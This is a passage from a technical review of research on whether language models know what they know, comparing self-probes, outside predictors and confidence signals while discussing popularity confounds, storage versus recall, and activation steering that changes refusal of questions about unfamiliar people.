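Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* by Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of their output, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

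### What equal and unequal scores mean

Two predictors can have the same AUROC and still contain different information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a model's hidden states (its activations at a given layer) predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, and answer probabilities combined with features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states to a baseline that included the question features raised the AUROC by about 0.05, so subtracting one score from the other would understate what the hidden states contribute.

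A probe can also beat an outside predictor without any self-knowledge, because a large model's activations may represent the question better than a simple program does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes did better than predictors based on question length and on the words in the question. But the activations predicted how hard people find a problem more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Much of a probe's advantage over these predictors could therefore come from a better estimate of general difficulty.

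### The Approximate Question-side Effect

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) proposes the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), a measure of how much of a probe's score comes from the question.

1. Ask Llama 3 8B a set of questions and grade its answers.
2. Record its hidden state at the point where the answer begins, and train a small neural network to predict from it whether the answer is correct. This is the probe.
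3. Pass the same questions through sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Train a second network of the same type to predict Llama's correctness from those numbers.
4. Calculate both AUROCs on test questions. The second is the AQE. Subtract it from the first.

Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's awareness of itself. They chose a tiny encoder because it can recognise a question's topic and type but stores few facts, so it should share little knowledge with Llama.

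One of their datasets is ParaRel, which has about 25,000 questions in 31 domains, such as people's fields of work. Llama answered almost everything correctly in some domains and almost nothing in others. Incomplete answer lists may contribute to this. For example, the dataset lists only "physics" as the correct answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can then use the fact that a question is about someone's field of work to predict that the answer will be marked wrong.

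Seo and colleagues therefore also tested the predictors on domains that were not in training. In the table, the Mintaka rows leave out yes/no and numerical questions. Explain is a set of requests to explain a named entity. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Dataset | Test domains | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Difference | Implied model signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.78 |
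| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.69 |
| Mintaka | Same as in training | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka | New | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.70 |
| Explain | Same as in training | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.81 |
| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.65 |

The first row shows that a probe's high AUROC can be misleading. The probe reaches 0.888, but a tiny encoder with almost no information about Llama reaches 0.826. On new domains, the encoder falls close to chance and the probe also loses much of its accuracy.

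The difference on ParaRel doubles when the domains are new. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies more on information about the model when the question is less informative. But the difference hardly changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain.

#### Why the scores do not subtract

AUROC isn't additive. A signal that scores 0.70 by itself adds 0.20 to a predictor at chance, but only about 0.03 to one that already scores 0.826, raising it to about 0.859. So when the question-only score is high, a small difference can still reflect a strong signal.

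A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the question and the model's own state supply two separate signals. Each has a normal distribution among right answers and another, equally wide, among wrong ones. The two signals are unrelated within each group, and the probe combines them as well as possible. If z(A) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability A, then:

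z(A_model)² = z(A_probe)² − z(A_question)²

A_model, shown in the last column of the table, is the AUROC that the model's own signal would have alone. It falls on new domains in all three datasets, even on ParaRel, where the simple difference doubled.

Real probes won't meet these assumptions exactly, and a probe trained on some domains may use the model's signal less well in other domains. Even so, the larger difference on ParaRel does not show that the probe relied more on self-knowledge. A safer test is to combine the two predictors and check whether the hidden state improves the question-only prediction, as in the regressions on page views.

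#### Why popularity can remain in the difference

The encoder's small size causes another problem. It can detect that a question is about a writer, but it may lack information about whether that writer is famous. Llama was trained on far more text and can recognise many more names. The probe can then beat the encoder just by detecting which names Llama recognises, and this advantage would still count as self-awareness after subtracting the AQE.

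Testing on new domains makes the problem worse. What the encoder learned about fields of work doesn't help with questions about capitals, but familiarity with the subject can indicate a right answer in both domains. If the probe relied on familiarity, its advantage over the encoder could grow as it did on ParaRel.

In Explain, the questions differ only in the name of the entity. The probe's advantage of 0.153 within familiar domains must therefore come from a better response to the names. This advantage could reflect what Llama knows about each entity or how well known the entity is. Seo and colleagues do not measure popularity, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

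The same caution applies to probes that work on new datasets. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than predictors without access to the activations, so they are unlikely to have learned only quirks of one dataset. But popularity affects accuracy in many datasets, so a probe that tracked popularity could transfer too.

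Seo and colleagues do not calculate the difference for answer probabilities. They argue that a single number can hold little information about the question, so confidence should mostly reflect the model. But popularity is also a single number, and Ni and colleagues found that answer probability follows it even among wrong answers. Confidence can still transfer better than a probe. When Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word, its first-token probabilities reached 0.731 on ParaRel's new domains, compared with 0.595 without that instruction and 0.703 for the probe.

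The simplest fix is to give the outside predictor each entity's page views as well as the encoder's output, because the encoder may lack that popularity information.

### Training one model on another's record

A larger language model can recognise more names than sBERT and may judge difficulty better. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) trained language models to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each predictor learned from about 10,000 examples of the target's past results. In the version most relevant here, it then received only the question and gave a probability for "yes" or "no".

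The design allows a direct comparison. Llama 3 70B can learn to predict itself from its own record, and Qwen2.5-72B can learn from the same record. If Llama has access to information about its own knowledge, it should predict itself better. These are the AUROCs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

| Target | Other model | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts target |
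|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Average | | 0.742 | 0.731 |

Xiao and colleagues find no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Comparing the averages is fair because every model appears once as predictor and once as target in each column, so a model that is good at predicting or easy to predict raises both averages equally. The self-prediction average is higher by 0.011, but that is too little to rely on, because repeating the training can change a score by as much. Qwen2.5-7B predicted itself with an AUROC of 0.730 in this comparison and 0.719 in another.

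Xiao and colleagues also emphasise accuracy, which is less informative here because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that always predicted a correct answer would do about as well as Llama, which predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, or Qwen, which predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time.

Showing the predictor the target's answer raises the average AUROC to 0.798 for self-prediction and 0.813 for prediction by the other model. Another model can check the answer against its own knowledge, while a model judging itself may repeat the mistake that led to the answer. Prediction by another model is useful for catching errors, but it tests knowledge of the subject as well as knowledge of the target model.

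#### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, and they call the result a generalized correctness model. Its input is the target model's name, the question and, in the full version, the target's response.

Without access to the response, the general predictor predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.781. Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's record reached 0.735, and Llama predicting its own correctness reached 0.728. The comparison shows that other models' records help to predict which questions Llama will get right, but not that Llama lacks information about itself, because the general predictor had eight times as many training examples.

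The full version reached 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on that model alone. It also reached 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model whose record was not in its training data. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers may therefore do better with such a predictor than with the model's own confidence.

This comparison has two weaknesses as a test of self-knowledge. First, Qwen3-8B has learned many of the same facts as the target and may partly judge whether it could answer the question itself, so holding its prediction fixed risks overmatching. Second, Xiao and colleagues have no popularity labels, so their results don't show how much of the shared signal comes from popularity.

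Similar comparisons about other behaviour have mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. Neither result concerns whether a model knows that an answer is correct.

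### Probes on other models' states

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can miss self-knowledge because models succeed and fail on many of the same questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual question datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

The researchers gave each question to all three models and recorded the hidden states at the question's last token, before any answer, in every fifth layer. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own states (a self-probe) or another model's (an outside probe). They also used the states of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into numbers as sBERT does but is hundreds of times larger. The main scores are AUROCs averaged over layers.

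On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage. For factual questions, outside probes matched them for two of the three target models. Gemma's self-probe did better than the other models' probes by about 0.02, but Gemma's states were also especially good at predicting the other models' results, so its advantage could come from representing questions better in general. Self-probes beat the embedding model slightly on factual questions but not in mathematics.

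Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside probe can benefit from this overlap because, if Gemma's states predict whether Gemma will answer correctly, they also predict fairly well whether Llama will. Equal scores could then mean either that neither model has self-knowledge or that both have it, mostly about the same facts.

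### Questions on which two models differ

To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues looked at disagreement subsets, the questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. For factual questions, each subset had about 800 to 2,300 questions. They trained the probes on all types of question, as before, and used disagreement only to select test questions.

Self-probes now did better than outside probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%. This seems to be the share of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, which is how they define the percentages in their detailed results. In AUROC itself, the advantage is smaller. A version of the analysis that also includes Qwen3-32B as a source of outside probes gives these figures for the three original models:

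| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Seven of the nine differences are statistically significant. The exceptions are Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B on Mintaka. Self-probes had no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes usually did better on GSM1K.

#### A penalty built into the test

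Disagreement subsets put outside probes at a disadvantage compared with self-probes. In each subset, Llama is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so a probe that detects the other model's success will rank Llama's wrong answers above its right ones.

Suppose that Llama and Gemma answer 1,000 questions, and that Gemma's states reveal perfectly whether Gemma is right.

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong |
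|---|---|---|
| Llama right | 500 | 100 |
| Llama wrong | 100 | 300 |

On all 1,000 questions, the probe on Gemma's states predicts Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. On the 200 questions where the models differ, its AUROC is 0, because it scores every question Llama gets wrong above every question Llama gets right. A self-probe on Llama that gave random scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions, so it would appear to have a large advantage even though it contained no information about Llama.

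Training new probes on the subset wouldn't solve this. Ashuach and colleagues point out that an outside probe could then learn to reverse the other model's signal, because within the subset the target always succeeds when the other model fails. They avoid this by training on the full data, but the penalty remains.

They do reply to a related objection, that disagreement questions are harder and so might favour self-probes. They argue that greater difficulty should weaken both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes weaken more. This answers the objection about difficulty but not the one about the penalty, because the penalty would also weaken the outside probes more.

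#### How good the self-probes are

The self-probe's AUROC helps show whether its advantage comes from a real signal or from a penalty on the outside probe. Ashuach and colleagues' detailed results list differences and percentages, which let us calculate both probes' scores. Dividing the difference by the percentage gives how far the outside probe's AUROC is below 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, so the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

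Across the nine combinations, the self-probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57, averaging about 0.54. The outside probes averaged about 0.52. Although these figures come from rounded numbers, they show that even the self-probes were barely better than chance on these questions.

Averaging over layers lowers the scores because the early layers contain little useful information. In a second set of results, apparently for each probe's best layer, the advantage is 0.03 to 0.08 and the self-probes score about 0.53 to 0.59. The advantage generally appears about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grows in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory, although the model could also be recognizing a familiar name over the same layers.

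The result is still informative despite the penalty, which arises only if the other model's states contain information specific to that model's success. If all three models' states reflected only shared difficulty, neither kind of probe would have a built-in disadvantage. The difference between facts and mathematics therefore suggests that the models' states contain some model-specific information about factual questions. The amount of this information is uncertain, because the advantage combines what the target's states reveal about the target with what the other model's states reveal about the other model.

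That information could still be familiarity. In a separate test on the full datasets, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's response to the list. On factual questions, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. Most of the signal therefore did not require a complete question, though it isn't purely familiarity with entities, because the lists include words such as "director" as well as names.

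#### A fairer disagreement test

An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it has no pattern of right and wrong answers that could be the opposite of the target's. Ashuach and colleagues describe this comparison only for the full test sets, but a researcher could also make it on the questions where Llama and Gemma differ. If Llama's self-probe beat the embedding model there, the penalty would be a much less likely explanation.

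A third answering model would also help. The researcher could select questions that only one of Llama and Gemma answers correctly, then compare Llama's self-probe with a probe on Qwen's states. Qwen may be right when Llama is right or when Gemma is, so the selection does not force Qwen's correctness to be the opposite of Llama's. The penalty could partly return if Qwen's knowledge resembled Gemma's much more than Llama's, which the researcher can check by counting how often Qwen's correctness matches each model's.

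If Gemma is better than Llama on obscure entities, page views will help predict which of the two is right on these questions too. The researcher should therefore report the AUROC of page views on the subset and compare probes within popularity levels.

### Choosing an outside predictor

| Outside predictor | What it captures | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Page views and question type | Measured fame and differences between types of question | Wording, topic within a type, and exposure that page views miss |
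| Question length and word counts | Simple differences in wording and topic | Popularity of names absent from its training questions |
| Small sentence encoder | Topic, question type and general meaning | Popularity of many names, and difficulty that depends on specialist knowledge |
| Large embedding model | The same, with better recognition of names | Differences between its exposure and the tested model's |
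| Generalized correctness model | Difficulty shared by many models | The tested model's own exposure; it may also remove knowledge that models share |
| Probe on another model's states | Difficulty, familiarity and the other model's knowledge | The same, with a penalty on disagreement subsets that this model helps to define |

For most studies, the best predictor combines a large embedding model with log page views and question type. The embedding model captures features of the question that are hard to list, and page views control for popularity even when the embedding model does not recognise a name. A small encoder needs little compute, so it is useful as a first check.

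As with the popularity-only baseline, the predictors being compared must have the same training data and equally flexible fits, and no entity may appear in both the training and test sets. A further test on question types absent from training shows whether the result depends on shortcuts like those in ParaRel.

The researcher should then add the tested model's confidence signal to the outside predictor and check whether held-out log loss and within-level AUROC improve. This also works for closed models, because the outside predictor needs only the questions and the graded results. For the confidence signal, the researcher can use stated confidence or agreement among answers instead of a probe.

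Generalized correctness models and probes on other models' states are best kept for a second, stricter test, as is matching on other models' success. The researcher should also report how often the models succeed on the same questions, since there is little model-specific knowledge to find when agreement is high.

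## What the remaining signal shows

Suppose a model names the mayors of 1,000 equally obscure villages, and its confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62. Suppose also that adding this confidence to an outside predictor improves its predictions. Page views, topic and question wording don't explain the result. But the model may still have no information about whether it has stored a particular mayor's name. Its confidence may instead reflect how much its training data covered each village, how strongly it links the village to one person, how easy the name is to guess, or how consistently it would give the same answer.

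### Rival explanations and their tests

The calculations on noisy measures showed that confidence can track a model's real exposure to a village and still predict correctness after regression on page views. The small advantage of probes on a model's own states could also come from this exposure. Comparing answers about the same village holds exposure to it constant, so if the AUROC then falls to 0.5, differences in exposure that page views don't measure are enough to explain the signal.

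A signal that survives this test may come from familiarity with the subject and the answer as a pair. For example, a model trained on forty articles about a village and a Madame Roux, who leads the local campaign against a wind farm, might confidently name her when asked who the mayor is. Wrong answers like this one, which appear with the subject about as often as right answers do, can help test this explanation. If the model is equally confident in both, its confidence reflects the association between two names. This explanation is plausible because Ni and colleagues found that, for films and songs, confidence in wrong answers rose with co-occurrence.

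Guessing can also produce a signal within one popularity level. A model may guess that someone called Kowalski was born in Poland, and be more confident about him than about someone whose name gives no hint. To test this, a researcher can ask the same question about an invented person with a similar name for each real person, and record the model's confidence. If its confidence about the invented people predicts correct answers about the real people as well as its confidence about the real people does, guessing is enough to explain the signal.

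Confidence may also reflect agreement among the model's repeated answers to the same question. Stored facts usually produce stable answers, but so do default guesses, such as "politician" for an unknown person's occupation. Researchers can test this by sampling many answers to each question and comparing confidence only between right and wrong answers with the same level of agreement.

The remaining possibility is that confidence depends on whether the model has retrieved the particular fact. Such a signal might not remain after all these tests, because co-occurrence and agreement are both higher for facts the model has learned well. Holding them fixed therefore risks overmatching, that is, removing part of the signal itself.

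Changing what the model knows would give more direct evidence. A researcher could train three copies of a model on ten extra sentences about each village. The first copy's sentences would say who the mayor is, the second's would give other facts about the village, and the third's would mention the village together with someone who isn't its mayor. If confidence rises equally in all three copies, it follows familiarity. If it rises only in the first and third, it follows the association between two names. If it rises only in the first, that would be good evidence that confidence depends on the fact. Park and colleagues compared fictional facts that a model had been trained on with ones it hadn't, but had no equivalent of the second and third copies.

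### Confidence in repeated errors

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence rises with agreement among its answers when every answer is wrong. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge, before answering, whether it could answer a question correctly. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions that the model got wrong all 16 times. Agreement is the share of the 16 samples that gave the most common wrong answer.

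| Agreement on the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 840 | 0.413 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 31 | 0.808 |

The judgment almost doubles from the first group to the last, although accuracy is zero in every group, so retrieval of the right answer can't explain the increase. However, the relation is weak for individual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and nearly three quarters of the questions are in the group with the least agreement.

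Popularity could explain part of the rise, because Fu and colleagues did not hold it fixed and a model may repeat the same answer more often when the subject is famous. Grading errors could also contribute. If the answer list lacks a valid answer, a model that has learned that answer will give it 16 times and be marked wrong each time. These cases would fall in the last group, which has only 31 questions. Checking those questions by hand would show how much grading errors matter.

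#### Adding text before the question

In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues placed short texts before 1,460 questions, leaving out texts that contained the correct answer. Comparing the same questions with and without added text holds the subject's popularity constant.

| Text before the question | Average judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
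| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Related and correct sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related but incorrect sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the difference of 0.490 in the judgment between related and unrelated words. Most of this difference comes from unrelated words lowering the judgment, perhaps because they make the prompt look odd. Related words raise the judgment by only 0.075 compared with no added text, and accuracy also rises by seven points, so some increase in confidence is justified.

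The incorrect sentences produce the highest judgment and the lowest accuracy in the table. This resembles Koriat's accessibility account of human memory, in which related information strengthens the feeling of knowing whether or not it is correct. But the model may instead have accepted a false sentence as the answer, in which case the result is little evidence of how it judges its own memory.

These results describe the trained judgment. Fu and colleagues point out that they did not run the same tests on the original model, so training may have created this sensitivity to agreement and context or only preserved it.

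#### Changing the facts in the model

If a model's confidence came directly from its stored facts, teaching it new facts should update its confidence automatically. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia answers. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the models' judgments fell in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519.

Training of this kind can damage a model generally, so a gentler version provides better evidence. In that version, Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own answers, and only the wrong words in them were corrected. Accuracy on new questions stayed about the same (67.2% before and 67.9% after), but the AUROC of the model's judgment on those questions fell from 0.688 to 0.603. Further training on the judgment itself raised the AUROC to 0.770, so the model still had usable information about its chances of success but had to relearn how to use it.

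Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, a method that rewrites chosen facts directly in a model's weights, which comes closer to changing a fact without adding exposure to its subject. The edit raised accuracy on 200 facts from 3.5% to 64%, but afterwards the model's judgment separated successful edits from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.553. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.04, so this result is compatible with chance. Edited facts may differ from facts a model learns by reading, and a signal that works for learned facts could miss edited ones. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model's confidence is based directly on stored facts.

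The location of a confidence signal in the network is weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in a question, then restored the model's activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back its original judgment. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect, whereas earlier research places the recall of facts about a third of the way through. They interpret the later signal as a judgment about the model's knowledge. But corrupting the name removes both the model's familiarity with the subject and its ability to recall the fact, so restoring either could bring back the judgment.

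### What models learn from their own record

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined which signal a model learns to use when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its result before answering, and the test questions came from categories not used in training.

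Accuracy on a question was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Agreement measured how concentrated its probabilities were on any one option. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has high agreement whether that option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 97% if the option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the average correlation was 0.73, but what the trained confidence followed depended on the questions. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show the difference:

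| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was far too confident when it consistently chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, although its actual accuracy was close to zero on many questions.

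Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic categories closely resembled one another, but the medical ones covered distinct topics. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to following agreement. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to agreement and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training questions. This analysis averages the results of all ten models, so it could miss differences between them.

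Yax and colleagues compare confidence that follows accuracy near the training data to what an outside observer could learn, even though it sounds like the better kind of self-knowledge. The model learns from its results on many similar questions which sorts it tends to get right. A probe trained on some French mayors and tested on others may get a high AUROC for much the same reason.

Agreement, on the other hand, is information about the model itself, which nobody can work out from page views alone. A model that responds to it can predict, to some extent, which questions it will answer correctly, and this is self-knowledge in the broad sense. But agreement doesn't let the model recognise errors it would repeat every time. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text as consistently as a fact, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from the inside.

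The study has no measure of popularity. A model's answers probably agree with each other more on topics that are common in its training data, so confidence that tracks agreement may also partly track exposure. Comparing answers matched on both popularity and agreement would show whether any other signal remains.

### Recognising someone without knowing the facts

Brzezinka's earlier study of the Bielik models suggests that familiarity and reliable answers do not always occur together. Besides using probes, he measured how evenly activity was spread across the neurons of a layer at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. This measure needs no training on labelled examples. The table compares how well the measure separated 42 famous Polish athletes from 42 invented ones with the number of famous athletes about whom the model answered correctly in all five attempts.

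| Model | AUROC, famous against invented | All five correct, strict judge | All five correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| Bielik-4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik-7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik-11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model recognises the famous names, although it is rarely right about the people. The same measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well as from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.971 to 1.000, so odd-looking invented names don't explain the result.

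Brzezinka also argues that familiarity and factual reliability grow differently as models get larger. The table is weaker evidence for this, because famous people are so easy to separate from invented ones that the score has little room to rise. In his later study, which used entities from ten popularity levels, the familiarity score's rank correlation with page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest. Familiarity therefore also seems to become more precise with size.

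That later study also contains evidence that familiarity depends on what a particular model has read. Two of the PLLuM models started as existing models that then received additional training on Polish text. In both cases, their familiarity scores followed Polish page views more closely than those of the original models:

| Original model | Correlation with page views | After Polish training | Correlation with page views |
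|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | PLLuM-8B | 0.359 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.102 | PLLuM-12B | 0.277 |

The models in each pair have the same architecture and size, so the Polish training is the likely cause. Page views can therefore represent one model's exposure much better than another's. A signal that remains after controlling for page views could be a better measure of the model's own exposure, especially if the model was trained mostly on text in other languages.

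#### Right and wrong answers about famous people

As a more direct test, Brzezinka trained probes on internal states to separate right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes, using three definitions of a correct result that required three, four or five correct attempts out of five. Eight combinations of model and definition had at least eight athletes in each group, correct and incorrect, and the best layer's AUROC across them ranged from 0.584 to 0.929.

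Choosing the best layer produces high scores even from meaningless labels. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels once for each combination, the best layer still scored between 0.67 and 0.82, and three of the eight real results were no better than their shuffled counterparts. He treats the highest real score, 0.929 for Bielik-11B, as only suggestive because it comes from nine athletes with wrong answers and 33 with right ones.

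These results also don't show that the models lack such a signal. In the most evenly balanced combination, with 19 athletes on one side and 23 on the other, the AUROC of 0.584 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the test could easily miss a moderately useful signal. Famous athletes also differ greatly in fame, so even a clear result would need a control for popularity within the group.

Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, predicts correctness better, with an AUROC of up to 0.872. But that figure covers all 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes. Most of the pairs used to calculate it contain athletes of very different popularity, so it can't be compared directly with the probe's results for famous athletes alone.

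Brzezinka's later paper cites Cheang and colleagues for the view that a model's internal states reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a false association that the model recalls easily could produce internal signals much like those of a correct one.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

A model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storage from retrieval by varying how much help a model gets. In one of their examples, a model may fail to answer "Oasis" when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet name the club when asked where Oasis first played.

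A fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either of two tasks: continuing the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, or answering a question with that text still in view. For the fact to count as known, the model must pass the same threshold on four questions without the text, two that ask for the fact in its original direction and two that reverse it. The tests covered 13 models and 2,150 facts, with and without thinking, meaning reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

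Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues also compare facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |

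Multiplying the two rows shows that the model can directly recall about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, that 60% would rise only to 63%. Most of the difference therefore comes from recall rather than storage, at least under these definitions.

The definitions exaggerate the contrast, however. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but all four questions to count as knowing it. Suppose its chance of passing any single task is 95% for popular facts and 90% for rare ones, and that the tasks are independent. It would count as having stored nearly all the facts in both groups, with a difference of less than one percentage point. But it would count as knowing 81% of the popular facts and only 66% of the rare ones, even though rarity lowered its chance of passing each storage and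 recall task equally. Real tasks aren't independent, so this is an extreme case, but a comparison using one task of each kind would be fairer.

The surrounding text could also help a model guess a fact it never learned. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that are hard to guess, and the effect of thinking suggests that their measure captures something about storage. Thinking let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. It also helped more with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for popular ones.

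#### Why storage and correctness need separate tests

Calderon and colleagues' results matter for interpreting confidence, although they did not measure it. A signal that perfectly separated the facts Gemini 3 Pro has stored from those it has not would be high for every rare fact the model recalls, but also for 86% of the rare facts it fails to recall. The signal's AUROC for predicting recall would therefore be 0.57 among the rare facts, and it would be 0.52 among the popular ones. A model could thus have excellent access to what it has stored and still score close to chance on the usual test of predicting recall.

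A better test of such access would use only questions the model gets wrong without thinking. Within a popularity level, the researcher could check whether the model is more confident about the facts it later recovers, either by thinking or by seeing the original text, than about the facts it doesn't recover. Psychologists test the feeling of knowing similarly, by asking whether people can recognise answers they failed to recall. Because thinking can also produce a correct guess, the answers should be hard to guess. The tests for familiarity and agreement still apply.

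The difference also affects when to collect confidence. A rating collected before the answer may reflect what the model has stored or how familiar the subject is, while one collected afterwards can also reflect how the attempt went. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues showed their trained judge increasing amounts of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 440 mathematics problems. The AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 with the full reasoning. Solving mathematics problems is different from recalling facts, but a similar rise on factual questions would suggest that much of the useful information comes from the attempt.

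### What makes a model refuse

Abstention needs a separate analysis because a model can have information about its knowledge without using it to decide whether to answer. Brzezinka's Bielik models almost never refused, although their activations clearly distinguished famous people from invented ones.

In other models, a familiarity signal can control refusal. Brzezinka attributes this finding to Ferrando and colleagues, who studied an older Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They found features that respond to whether the model recognises an entity. Changing the strength of these features changed whether the model refused to answer.

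Brzezinka ran a related experiment on Gemma-4-12B. He averaged its activations in one layer for 42 well-known athletes and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, which gave a direction that represents familiarity. He then added different amounts of this direction to the activations while the model answered questions about who each athlete was.

| Athletes | Change to the activations | Refusals before | Refusals after |
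|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | Less familiar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure and invented | More familiar | 73% | 0% |

Adding the familiarity direction made the model write fluent, made-up biographies of people it had no information about. Adding random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense, so arbitrary changes to the activations do not explain the effect.

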